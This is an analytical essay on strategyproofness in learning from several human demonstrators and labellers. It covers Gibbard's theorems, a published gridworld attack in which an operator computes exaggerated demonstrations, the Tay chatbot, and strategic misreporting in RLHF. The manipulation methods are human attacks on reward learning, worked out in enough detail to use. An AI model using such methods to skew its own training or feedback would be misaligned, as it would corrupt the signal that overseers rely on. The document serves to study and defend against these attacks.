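This definition doesn't require honesty. In the game above, each operator's dominant strategy is to put all the apparent value on their favourite arm, even if the operators may imitate any unit-sum utilities. If operator 1 does this, arm 1 has a total of at least 1 and no other arm can exceed 1. Arm 1 wins outright unless operator 2 has put everything on a different arm. A coin toss then decides between the two arms, and no other strategy would do better for operator 1. The mechanism is therefore straightforward, although it ends in a coin toss between the studies.

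A designer can turn any straightforward mechanism into an honest one. Conitzer and Walsh describe the general result, the revelation principle, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. The robot asks people what they want and plays each person's dominant strategy for them, so telling the truth becomes dominant and the outcome stays the same. Researchers who study direct reports usually call such a mechanism strategyproof.

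Adding a third operator can remove the dominant strategy, so that an operator's best demonstration depends on what the others do. Suppose each of three people demonstrates one pull, and the robot repeats the arm with the most pulls, breaking ties at random. Operator 1 still has utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the others have pulled arms 1 and 3, operator 1 should pull arm 1. If they have pulled arms 2 and 3, operator 1 should pull arm 2, which then wins outright and gives a utility of 0.4, because pulling arm 1 would produce a three-way tie with an expected utility of 0.33.

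### Gibbard's theorems

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a theorem that Vlek (2009) states in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides: every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial. A game form is a rule that takes one strategy from each player and returns an outcome without using chance. The players may have any preferences over the outcomes. A game form is dictatorial if one player can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

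The proof builds a group ranking from the game form. It assigns each player a dominant strategy for every ranking they might have. One outcome ranks above another if the game form returns it when all players move those two outcomes to the top of their rankings and play the strategies assigned to them. This group ranking satisfies every condition of Arrow's theorem, a result about combining rankings, except the one that forbids a dictator, so by the theorem there must be a dictator.

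This leaves designers with two options if the robot may not choose at random. It can always do what operator 1 demonstrates, which is a dictatorship, or it can restrict itself to two outcomes, which Gibbard calls a duple mechanism. For example, three people could vote on which of two studies the robot should clean. Nobody gains by voting for the study they like less, but the robot will never clean the kitchen, even if all three want it to.

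The ban on chance matters even with two operators who give one demonstration each. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered arm instead of at random, an operator with utilities (0.4, 0, 0.6) no longer has a dominant strategy. If the other operator has pulled arm 2, this operator gets 0.4 by pulling arm 1 and nothing by pulling arm 3, but if the other has pulled arm 3, this operator does best by pulling arm 3 too.

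Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked how much a lottery could help. He gives two examples in which nobody gains by misreporting a ranking. The first draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the running example, the first method gives each study a one-half chance, for a total utility of 0.6. Under the second, the operators always disagree about which of the two options is better, so if a coin settles the tie, each arm has a one-third chance and the total is 0.67. That is slightly better, but in a house with many rooms that nobody cares about, the second method would often have the robot clean one of them.

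He proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings without ties is a lottery over rules that are each unilateral or duple. In a unilateral rule, only one person can affect the outcome. That person need not be a dictator, because the rule may limit their options. For instance, a robot could let operator 1 choose between the kitchen and a coin toss between the studies. Operator 1 would choose the kitchen, which is the best room for the pair, but operator 2's tastes would have no influence on the outcome.

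Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended this from ballots to any kind of strategy, as a theory of demonstrations requires. His result covers game forms with finitely many outcomes, players and strategies, in which each combination of strategies leads to a lottery over outcomes. If such a game form is straightforward, then on a domain that gives each player a dominant strategy for each utility scale, it is a probability mixture of game forms, each unilateral or duple.

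The condition about the domain is easiest to understand from the game between two exaggerating operators. If both drive normally, the robot picks the kitchen, a choice that depends on both operators and fits neither category. But normal driving is not a dominant strategy. In the dominant strategies, each operator puts everything on one arm. If we keep only those strategies, the robot's rule amounts to tossing a coin to decide which operator to obey.

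Two of Gibbard's corollaries restrict strategyproof voting rules when there are at least three options. If a strategyproof rule never adopts an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be a lottery over dictators. If it also never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for some other lottery, it must have a single fixed dictator. This second requirement is the ex ante Pareto condition from Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum. Picking an operator at random violates it in the running example, because both operators expect 0.3 and would prefer the kitchen, which gives each of them 0.4.

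### How demonstrations fit the premises

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to apprenticeship learning by treating each demonstration as a strategy. The theorem requires only that the number of strategies be finite, and a task with finitely many states, actions and time steps has finitely many trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The number may still be huge. For example, a robot that can move in four directions for 40 steps has about 10²⁴ sequences of moves. The robot's learning and planning together form a rule that takes one trajectory from each operator and returns a lottery over the robot's own trajectories.

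The theorem also assumes that operators care only about what the robot does afterwards. But someone who drives the robot to their study gets a clean study from the demonstration itself, while a voter gets no comparable benefit from casting a ballot. The demonstration weight κ measures how much the operator cares about this direct result relative to the robot's later behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues point out that κ rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. If two people drive for an afternoon and the robot then cleans for years, κ is close to zero and a demonstration is almost entirely a vote on the robot's later behaviour. When κ is large, the theorem no longer applies, and operators may have good reason to demonstrate what they want.

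Finally, the theorem requires that people can have any preferences over the outcomes. This condition holds for a single choice of arm, because making utilities add up to 1 doesn't rule out any ranking of arms or lotteries. It fits longer tasks less well, because rewards add up over the steps. Suppose the robot pulls twice, choosing arm a or arm b each time. Anyone who prefers a to b must rank two pulls of a above one of each, and one of each above two pulls of b, so nobody can like one of each best. The theorem still applies to a method that has to work for single choices, but for one particular long task there may be honest mechanisms that the theorem doesn't cover.

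The theorem also doesn't imply that people will cheat. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity among the reasons why a voter may not manipulate. But Conitzer and Walsh argue that a manipulable rule can do damage in other ways. People who understand the rule get more influence than people who don't, everyone may waste effort working out how to vote, and a popular option can lose because each voter expects it to. Designers may never find out this has happened, because they have only the strategic votes.

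### Ways round the theorem

Designers can avoid Gibbard's conclusion by dropping one of its premises. The best-known way is to assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. For this case, Conitzer and Walsh describe the median rule, which lines up everyone's favourites and picks the middle one. An extreme vote moves the median no further than a moderate vote on the same side, so voters gain nothing by exaggerating.

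The median rule works well in the running example. If the kitchen lies between the two studies on the line, both operators have single-peaked preferences. The rule needs an odd number of votes, so the designer can add a fixed vote for the kitchen. The votes are then arms 1, 2 and 3, and the median is the kitchen. Operator 1 can change this only by voting for arm 3, which they like least. The robot therefore chooses a compromise that neither operator demonstrates, and neither can gain by lying. But it would also choose the kitchen if the operators' utilities were (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0.98), even though the kitchen would then give the pair a total of 0.04 and either study would give them 0.98. Fickinger and colleagues reject this rule because real reward functions often have several peaks. For example, someone may be happy with a clean study or a clean bathroom and indifferent to everything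 in between.

Payments can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each person pays for the loss that their presence causes everyone else. Suppose that one unit of utility is worth one unit of money to both operators. Without operator 1, the robot would clean operator 2's study, which is worth 0.6 to operator 2. With operator 1 present, it cleans the kitchen, which is worth 0.4 to each operator, so operator 1 pays 0.2 and keeps a net 0.2. If operator 1 exaggerates and gets their own study cleaned, operator 2 gets nothing, so operator 1 pays 0.6 for something worth 0.6 and ends up worse off than if they had been honest.

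Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out because no money passes between the robot and its users in their setting. They also discuss a related scheme in which voters pay to register stronger preferences, and say that willingness to pay is hard to connect to utility when people have unequal wealth. This objection seems strong in a household, where the highest earner could outbid the others for the robot's time.

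The remaining hope is that manipulation might be possible but too hard to work out. Conitzer and Walsh trace this idea to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues. Difficulty offers no protection when the option with the most votes wins, since a voter who wants an option to win can vote for it. But under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Fickinger and colleagues reject this hope for apprenticeship learning because they found a fast way to manipulate a common algorithm.

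### Manipulating a robot in a gridworld

Their attack targets a robot that pools everyone's trajectories, fits a single reward to them by maximum-entropy inference, and then computes the best policy for that reward. Fickinger and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 6 grid with three features, where two simulated operators each gave one 40-step trajectory. The second operator had reward weights (0.9, 1, 0), so they liked the first two features about equally and didn't care about the third.

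The second operator chose a trajectory by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem with a squared term in its objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities ρ of being in each cell and taking each action at each time step. It maximises

(reward collected during the demonstration) − λ × ‖φ(ξ²) − (2E[φ | w] − φ(ξ¹))‖²

Here φ(ξ¹) and φ(ξ²) are the feature counts of the two demonstrations, E[φ | w] is the feature count of the policy the second operator wants the robot to follow, and λ sets how much the robot's later behaviour matters. The constraints ensure that the probabilities describe a possible walk through the grid from the given start.

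The expression in the inner brackets is the ideal demonstration. The robot learns from the average of the two feature counts, so to move that average to E[φ | w], the second operator has to overshoot by as much as the first operator falls short. Suppose the second operator wants the robot to spend 30 steps on feature 2 and none on feature 3, and the first operator has demonstrated the reverse. The ideal demonstration then has 60 steps on feature 2 and minus 30 on feature 3. No 40-step trajectory has these counts, so the program searches for a feasible trajectory that comes close.

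Exaggerating helped the second operator in only one of the two cases tested. When the first operator had weights (1, 0, 0), the second did best by driving honestly, because the first already wanted something that the second valued at 0.9 and there was little to correct. When the first operator had weights (0, 0, 1), and so wanted only what the second didn't care about, the program found a trajectory that was better for the second than the honest one. The mechanism was therefore not straightforward, since the second operator's best demonstration depended on the first's preferences.

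This evidence is a fairly weak guide to how often people would cheat. It comes from one small grid and two opponents, and the program finds only an approximate best response. The second operator also knew the first operator's trajectory and the robot's algorithm, which few real operators would. But even one case in which honesty isn't the best strategy means designers can't guarantee that it always is.

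### Why the manipulation is easy to compute

In the follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues generalise the attack to N operators. The robot's fitted model again matches the average of the demonstrated feature counts, so operator i aims at

N × E[φ | wᵢ] − (sum of the other operators' feature counts)

and looks for the trajectory whose counts are closest to it.

Checking every trajectory would take far too long, but the feature counts depend only on the probabilities ρ, which are far fewer. With 30 cells, four moves and 40 steps, there are 4,800 probabilities, compared with about 10²⁴ sequences of moves. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. Recovering a trajectory from the probabilities takes linear time. In the gridworld, the solver finished very quickly.

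The result shows that computing time won't protect a robot of this kind, but the program doesn't quite solve the operator's real problem. It uses closeness to the operator's ideal feature counts as a stand-in for high reward, and those counts include features the operator doesn't care about. Suppose operator 1 wants clean floors and is indifferent to noise, while operator 2 drives very noisily. The program's solution may have operator 1 drive extra quietly to bring the average noise back down, even if the floors get less clean.

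### Robots that copy and robots that optimise

Whether exaggeration pays at all depends on what the robot does with the average. Suppose it exactly reproduces the average feature counts of the demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, and that rewards are linear in the features. Operator i's reward from the robot is then

wᵢ · (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N = wᵢ · φ(τᵢ) / N + (a part that depends only on the others)

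The operator controls only the first term, which is largest when they demonstrate the trajectory they like best. Demonstrating honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for every operator, even if κ is zero. Overshooting moves the average, but every step away from operator i's best trajectory lowers their reward.

This agrees with the 1978 theorem. As with the like-minded teachers, matching the average gives everyone the same expected reward as copying an operator picked at random. Like the ballot in the hat, that is a lottery over unilateral mechanisms. It never weighs one person's wishes against another's, which keeps operators honest but also prevents it from finding a compromise. This is why feature matching gave the pair only 0.6 in the running example instead of 0.8.

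The robot in the gridworld fits a noisy model with the same feature counts as the demonstrations. It then computes the best policy for the fitted reward, and this policy generally has different counts. For example, if the features are arms, and 51 per cent of the pooled demonstrations are of arm 1 and 49 per cent are of arm 3, the robot pulls arm 1 every time. Operators therefore have a reason to shift the average, since a small shift can completely change what the robot does.

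The earlier case with three operators shows the difference. Operator 1 has utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the other two have pulled arms 2 and 3.

| Operator 1 pulls | Reward from a robot that copies the average | Reward from a robot that optimises the pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, their favourite | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Arm 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

So the claim that people can easily manipulate feature matching holds for a robot that optimises the reward it has inferred from the pooled demonstrations, but not for one that only matches the feature counts.

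### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned to converse from the messages it received. By their account, it took a group of pranksters less than 24 hours to get Tay to mix racist comments into its conversation. They point out that Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, and that its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person while users wanted entertainment. They add that the pranksters, who wanted something different from other users, gained unusual influence by sending extreme messages and a great many of them. The paper focuses mainly on manipulable inputs and extreme messages.

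Tay partly fits the theory, since its users had conflicting aims, knew that it was learning, and lost almost nothing by sending an extreme message. But Gibbard's theorems concern people who misrepresent what they want, and the pranksters may have wanted a racist chatbot and demonstrated that. A strategyproof mechanism would not have stopped them. Even a chatbot that copied a random user's messages, which gives nobody a reason to lie, would have been racist as often as it picked a prankster. The bandit and gridworld models also give each person equal weight, while a Tay user could gain more weight by sending more messages. Tay seems a better illustration of the need to decide who counts as a principal, and how much weight each one gets, than of strategic exaggeration.

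### Strategic answers in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, is a closer match. Developers ask labellers which of two outputs they prefer, fit a reward function to the answers, and train the model to maximise it. Comparing outputs, unlike cleaning a room, has no direct result for the labeller, so κ is zero and an answer is only a vote on what the model should do.

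Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k labellers whose rewards are linear in known features. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different feature weights. They find that labellers can manipulate both Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, even though both methods were designed for labellers who disagree.

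Their counterexample for the first method has two possible actions. Action a has features (½, ½) and action b has features (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. If both are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth ¾, so the method picks a, which gives labeller 1 a reward of ½. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, with weights (1, −1), a appears to be worth only ½ and b still ¾. The method then picks b, and labeller 1 gets ¾. The same pretence makes MaxMin-RLHF pick b when labeller 2 has weights (½, ½), because labeller 1 appears to get nothing from a. Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that ordinary training on pooled comparisons implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that can reward misreporting.

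In the worst case, one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the welfare. For example, suppose ten labellers each value action a at about 0.1 and action b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. Action a is best, with a total value of about 1. Action b also scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller answers as if only this feature mattered, b appears to be worth slightly more than a. The method then picks b, and the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01.

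The damage is this large because the method lets one labeller claim as much reward as the other ten have between them. If everyone's weights had the same length, *a* would be worth about 10 in total and a single labeller could claim at most about 1 for *b*. The example therefore depends partly on how the method scales different people's rewards, but normalising the weights wouldn't make the method strategyproof, because one labeller could still change the outcome of a close decision.

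Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k people has a worst-case welfare of at most 1/k of the best possible. The proof resembles an extreme version of the kitchen example. Each person values their own study at 1, a shared kitchen at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The kitchen is worth nearly k in total, but by Gibbard's theorem a strategyproof method can do little except follow one person's preferences, which is worth about 1. Voting on random pairs doesn't help, because the proof includes so many possible shared rooms that a random pair hardly ever contains the right one. With ten people, a strategyproof method can lose nine tenths of the best possible welfare. With two people the limit is a half, so the running example, where copying a random operator achieves three quarters, is milder than the worst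 case.

The proposed method drops one of Gibbard's premises. It estimates each labeller's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature, as in the rule for single-peaked preferences. If three labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and it stays 0.3 even if the third labeller claims 5 instead of 0.9. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all plausible medians.

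Using the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie only if the policy can set each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on the sign of its median weight. Each feature becomes a separate vote between two outcomes, so operators have no reason to lie. The condition might hold for a robot with separate settings for speed and volume, but it fails for a robot that can clean only one room at a time, because more time in the study means less in the kitchen. With two operators, the rule also offers no protection unless the designer adds a fixed vote, because the ordinary median of two numbers is their average.

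Even under these conditions the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can create small gains from lying. With d features and n comparisons from each labeller, those gains shrink in proportion to √(d/n), so halving them takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost welfare is roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. With ten features, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes 1,000 labellers. Bringing the second down to 0.1 as well would then take a billion comparisons from each of them. This is an upper bound and real performance may be much better, but it provides no practical guarantee.

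The first term also depends on the median being close to the average when there are many labellers. That holds if tastes are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so more of the feature would raise total welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the method minimises the feature. Recruiting more labellers doesn't change this. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, even when their strong feelings are sincere.

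Other researchers have tried using payments to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a VCG-style scheme for fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained model. The scheme combines reward models from several participants who could each gain by manipulating the training rule. The survey also points to older "peer prediction" methods, which use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications. Payments suit fine-tuning better than they suit a household, since developers often pay labellers already. But a VCG-style rule would charge labellers for changing the outcome, and few contractors would accept those terms. It seems better suited to a handful of companies that share the cost of a model and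 want different things from it.

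## When the cost of a false demonstration keeps operators honest

Gibbard's theorems apply when the demonstration weight κ is close to zero, but operators are often affected by the results of their own demonstrations. If operator 1 drives the robot to the kitchen just to influence its later behaviour, their study stays dirty that day. In their follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. They argue that an operator then loses more by giving a false demonstration than they can gain from it.

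In their model, each operator chooses a demonstration to maximise

κ × (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's later behaviour)

If every round matters equally, κ is the number of demonstrations the operator gives divided by the number of rounds in which the robot acts. An operator who demonstrates for 20 rounds before the robot acts for 10 has a κ of 2.

### How large the cost has to be

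Let L be the least an operator can lose by demonstrating something worse than their favourite, and let G be the most they could gain from the robot by doing so. A false demonstration then changes their total by at most G − κL, so honesty is best whenever

κL > G

Operator 1 has utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), so a false demonstration loses at least 0.2, the loss from pulling arm 2. The most it could gain is 0.6, by moving the robot from arm 3 to arm 1. Honesty is therefore best if κ is above 3, whatever rule the robot uses. This condition is demanding, because if both operators give more than three demonstrations for each round in which the robot acts, the operators act in more than six rounds out of seven.

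Fickinger and colleagues give two bounds of this form. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, an operator who lies loses at least 1 and gains at most M, so any κ above M is enough. For other rewards the bound is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one (not the discount factor here). Both bounds are 3 in the running example. M/γ is 0.6/0.2, and multiplying operator 1's utilities by five gives the whole numbers 3, 2 and 0, so M is 3.

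Their conclusion that every mechanism is straightforward above these bounds doesn't quite hold when someone has two favourite arms. Suppose three people each pull one arm, the robot repeats the most popular one, and one of the three has utilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). This person should pull arm 1 if the others have pulled arms 1 and 3, and arm 2 if they have pulled arms 2 and 3. No value of κ gives this person a dominant strategy, although they will always pull one of their favourites. Exact ties between arms are probably rare, but in longer tasks many routes can be equally good.

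Longer tasks also need a larger κ, because M limits the reward for a single step and the robot may act for many steps. Suppose three operators each drive for 40 steps. The robot then spends 40 steps in whichever room they visited most, and a tie goes to the highest-numbered room. At each step, operator 1 gets 2 from room 1, 1 from room 2 and nothing from room 3. Operator 2 spends all 40 steps in room 2, and operator 3 spends all 40 in room 3. If operator 1 stays in room 1, the three rooms tie and the robot goes to room 3. If operator 1 spends one step in room 2, the robot goes there instead, and operator 1 gains 40.

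Here M is 2, so a κ of 3 satisfies the published bound, but the operator loses only 3 × 1 = 3 by lying. The safe threshold is 80, the largest possible total over the 40 steps. When rewards are not whole numbers, the loss from lying also has to be measured over whole routes, since two routes can have very similar totals even if their individual steps differ a lot.

Fickinger and colleagues also varied this weight in their gridworld, with the first operator always honest. Once the second operator's weight on their own demonstration exceeded about 100, honesty became their best choice, and the welfare from the robot's behaviour rose significantly. This supports the general idea, but the figure of 100 can't be compared with M/γ, because the program used to find the second operator's best demonstration measures influence over the robot as a squared distance between feature counts, not as reward.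 If a count is 30 steps from its target, moving one step closer reduces the squared distance by 59, from 900 to 841. The threshold of about 100 may therefore mostly reflect these units.

### Three operators with one vote each

The bounds cover every possible rule, including rules designed to reward lying, so a much smaller κ may be enough for a particular rule. Fickinger and colleagues calculate the κ required for the three-person vote over three arms, with ties broken at random.

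Call one person's utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃, adding up to 1. If the other two people agree, this person can't change the result. If one of the others has pulled this person's favourite, pulling it too makes it win. A false pull can help only when the others have split between the two arms this person likes less. An honest pull then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while pulling the second-favourite arm makes that arm win. Lying pays if

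κu₂ + u₂ > κu₁ + 1/3

For utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, this holds only when κ is below 1/3, so the vote needs a ninth of the κ that the general bound requires.

The share of all possible preferences for which lying can pay follows from some geometry. The ordered utilities fill a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line between honest and dishonest preferences starts at the last of these corners and meets the opposite side where u₂ = (κ + 1/3)/(2κ + 1). Along that side u₂ runs from 0 to 1/2, so lying can pay for a share of

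1 − 2(κ + 1/3)/(2κ + 1) = 1/(3(2κ + 1))

The last column below assumes that three people's utilities are independent and that all unit-sum utilities are equally likely.

| κ | Share of preferences for which lying can pay | Chance that this includes at least one of three people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 70% |
| 1/3 | 20% | 49% |
| 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% |

The follow-up paper gives the same shares, 1/3 at κ = 0 and 1/9 at κ = 1. The first paper, by Fickinger and colleagues, gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that are open to manipulation when people announce a vote but not when they demonstrate it, but by this calculation that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9.

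The share never reaches zero, because some people are almost indifferent between their two best arms and lose very little by switching. Preventing the lie also doesn't always help the group. Suppose operator 1 has utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), operator 2 cares only about arm 2, and operator 3 has utilities (0, 0.4, 0.6). If all three are honest, the arms tie and each person expects 0.33 from the robot. If operator 1 pulls arm 2 instead, the robot picks arm 2 and the three get 0.4, 1 and 0.4, so all of them do better from its choice. Operator 1 would tell this lie at κ = 0 but not at κ = 1, where they would lose more by pulling arm 2 than they would gain from the robot's choice, so the group misses out on the compromise.

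### How many pulls each operator needs

In the bandit apprentice, operators usually pull many arms before the robot takes over, so a lie may have to be repeated. The first paper has a theorem about this for a robot that gives each operator n pulls and then makes one pull itself. Let f be a share of honest pulls, Δ the smallest loss from a false pull, and R* the reward of the operator's favourite arm. An operator who is honest in less than a share f of their pulls loses more than n(1 − f)Δ, and can gain at most R* from the robot. The theorem states that any such strategy is worse than a truthful one if

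n > R* / ((1 − f)Δ)

In the running example, R* is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2. For f = 1/2, the formula gives n > 6, so with seven pulls each, neither operator should lie more than half the time. The theorem doesn't rule out one or two false pulls, each of which loses the operator only 0.2.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore pair the theorem with a rule that ignores occasional lies. The robot counts the arm each operator pulled most often as that person's vote, then keeps pulling the arm with the most votes. Someone who pulls their favourite more than half the time has voted for it, and their false pulls don't change that vote. With enough pulls, honesty becomes the best strategy under a rule that has no dictator and can choose any arm.

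The number of pulls each operator needs depends on the smallest gap between an operator's best two arms that the designer wants to cover. If every operator's gap is more than 0.01 and nobody's favourite is worth more than 0.6, each operator needs more than 2 × 0.6/0.01 = 120 pulls. No fixed number covers every near-tie, but the guarantee extends to everyone as the number of pulls grows without limit.

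These numbers are for a single pull by the robot. If the robot acts 1,000 times, operators in the running example need more than 6,000 pulls each. Such long demonstrations conflict with handing over at the time that minimises regret. For noisy operators at β = 2 in a game of 10,000 rounds, the approximate formula gives about 675 rounds to each operator and the other 8,650 to the robot, so κ is only about 0.08. To reach a κ of 3, each operator would have to drive for nearly 26,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole game.

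### When operators can react to each other

The theorem compares what an operator loses on their own pulls with what they might gain from the robot. But in the first paper's model, operators also get rewards from each other's pulls and can see what everyone has done so far. An example with seven pulls per operator shows that the theorem fails under these conditions.

Suppose operator 1 goes first in each round. Operator 2 pulls arm 3 if operator 1 has ever pulled arm 1, and pulls arm 1 otherwise. If operator 1 is honest, they get 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 from their own pulls and nothing from operator 2's. If they always pull arm 2, they get 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 from their own pulls and 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 from operator 2's, or 7.0 in total. The robot's single pull adds at most 0.6 in either case, so honesty still earns less. By the theorem, a strategy with no honest pulls should always be worse than honesty.

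Operator 2 would have little reason to behave this way, since pulling arm 1 earns them nothing. More plausibly, the two could make a deal in which operator 2 cleans the kitchen as long as operator 1 does, and otherwise cleans their own study. If both keep to the deal, each gets 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 from the demonstrations, compared with 4.2 if both always pull their favourites. The robot then sees both pull arm 2 and repeats it. The operators' "untruthful" pulls lead the robot to the best room for the pair while the deal lasts, though it may break down near the end, when there is little cooperation left to lose.

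The theorem does hold if nobody's pulls depend on anyone else's, for instance because the operators can't see each other's demonstrations. Operator 2's pulls are then worth the same to operator 1 whatever operator 1 does, so they don't affect whether operator 1 gains by lying. If operators can react, adding more pulls doesn't help, because the rewards they can offer each other grow as fast as the loss from lying. The follow-up paper avoids the problem by leaving other people's demonstrations out of each operator's reward. That assumption seems unrealistic in a shared house, where anyone can see which room is clean.

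### Exaggeration that costs nothing

In both papers, an operator is honest if they demonstrate their favourite. To find the kitchen, a robot also needs information about how much each person values their second choice, and the loss from a false demonstration doesn't keep operators honest about that.

At β = 2, operator 1 naturally cleans their own study 51 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.44 per demonstration. With the exaggeration described earlier, they clean it 79 per cent of the time and earn 0.51. Exaggerating both influences the robot and gives operator 1 a cleaner study, so raising κ makes exaggeration more attractive.

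A high κ therefore discourages operators from hiding their favourite, but not from overstating how much they prefer it. It may also make them more careful, since more depends on each demonstration. The robot would then see fewer of the mistakes that reveal the value of the kitchen.

### Cheap watching makes lying cheap

In the single-person bandit of Chan and colleagues, the robot loses little by watching because it doesn't have to carry out the person's suggestions, and the person gains nothing by misleading a robot that shares their goal. When two people disagree, a suggestion that the robot doesn't carry out serves only as a vote, so Operator 1 loses nothing by making a false suggestion.

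A robot could compromise by carrying out each suggestion with probability e. In the running example, a false suggestion for arm 2 then lowers operator 1's welfare by 0.2e on average. But an honest suggestion of either study also lowers the pair's average welfare by 0.1e, because the robot could have cleaned the kitchen instead. Halving e halves both the loss from honest suggestions and the penalty for lying.

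Guaranteeing honesty can lose more welfare than it gains. Suppose the robot will act alone for Q rounds. Under the general bound, it must first carry out more than 3Q suggestions from each operator, or more than 6Q in total. If the operators honestly suggest their own studies, these rounds lose more than 6Q × 0.1 = 0.6Q in welfare. Cleaning the kitchen afterwards instead of a study gains only 0.1Q. A rule that is harder to exploit than the worst case would need fewer demonstrations, but the loss and the gain would still shrink together.

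The calculation changes if people would be driving anyway. Fickinger and colleagues have in mind demonstrations that people give while doing their own work, such as those from operators who already use a machine every day. Recording this work causes no further loss of welfare. But the operators' incentives can still change once they learn that the robot will take over for a long time, because κ depends on what they expect the robot to do later.

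More demonstrations generally favour honesty, because an operator who lies about their favourite has to keep repeating the lie. But the effect depends on the ratio of demonstrations to robot actions, not on the number of demonstrations. A million demonstrations followed by ten million robot actions still gives a κ of 0.1. Alternating between short periods of watching and acting doesn't help either, because the ratio within each cycle is the same. Unlimited demonstrations ensure honesty about favourites only if the robot acts alone for a small share of the time, which leaves it few chances to use what it has learned.

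### Lying costs in economics

*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) traces the economics literature on costly lies back to Lacker and Weinberg (1989). *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives a general model in which each type of person incurs some cost for imitating each other type. These costs are all zero in ordinary voting, while in "partial verification" each lie is either costless or impossible. Collegial mechanisms fall in between, because the cost to an operator of pulling arm a is κ × (reward of their favourite − reward of a).

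Kephart shows that aiming for honesty can be a mistake when lies have a cost. In his example, Pam is selling a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. Pam gets 20 if Beth accepts. Using dyes and scents, Pam can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30.

If Beth accepts any crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten crate as decent and still makes 10. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam disguises decent produce as fresh but not rotten produce, because disguising rotten produce as fresh would cost more than the sale is worth. Beth then makes the right decision every time, although Pam lies about decent produce. No rule that keeps Pam honest achieves this, so the revelation principle, by which a designer can turn any working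 mechanism into an honest one, fails here in its usual form. A robot's designer might likewise do better with a rule that corrects for some exaggeration, but Kephart notes that such rules can be computationally hard to find.

Which behaviour is penalised also matters. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, would not have picked up racist comments if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of an anonymous Twitter feed, because users would have had more to lose. This seems plausible, but whereas honest demonstrations carry no penalty in the collegial model, people using work accounts would risk a penalty for offensive messages whether or not they were sincere. Work accounts would therefore also discourage people from expressing unpopular views they really hold.

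In some economic models, a much weaker reason to be honest is enough. In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) prove that if people prefer telling the truth, however slightly, a simple mechanism can achieve any social goal that meets a condition called separable punishment. Roughly, this means the mechanism can punish one person without affecting another. The participants must also know each other's preferences. Flatmates might, but a robot that cleans one room at a time can hardly punish one of them without affecting the rest.

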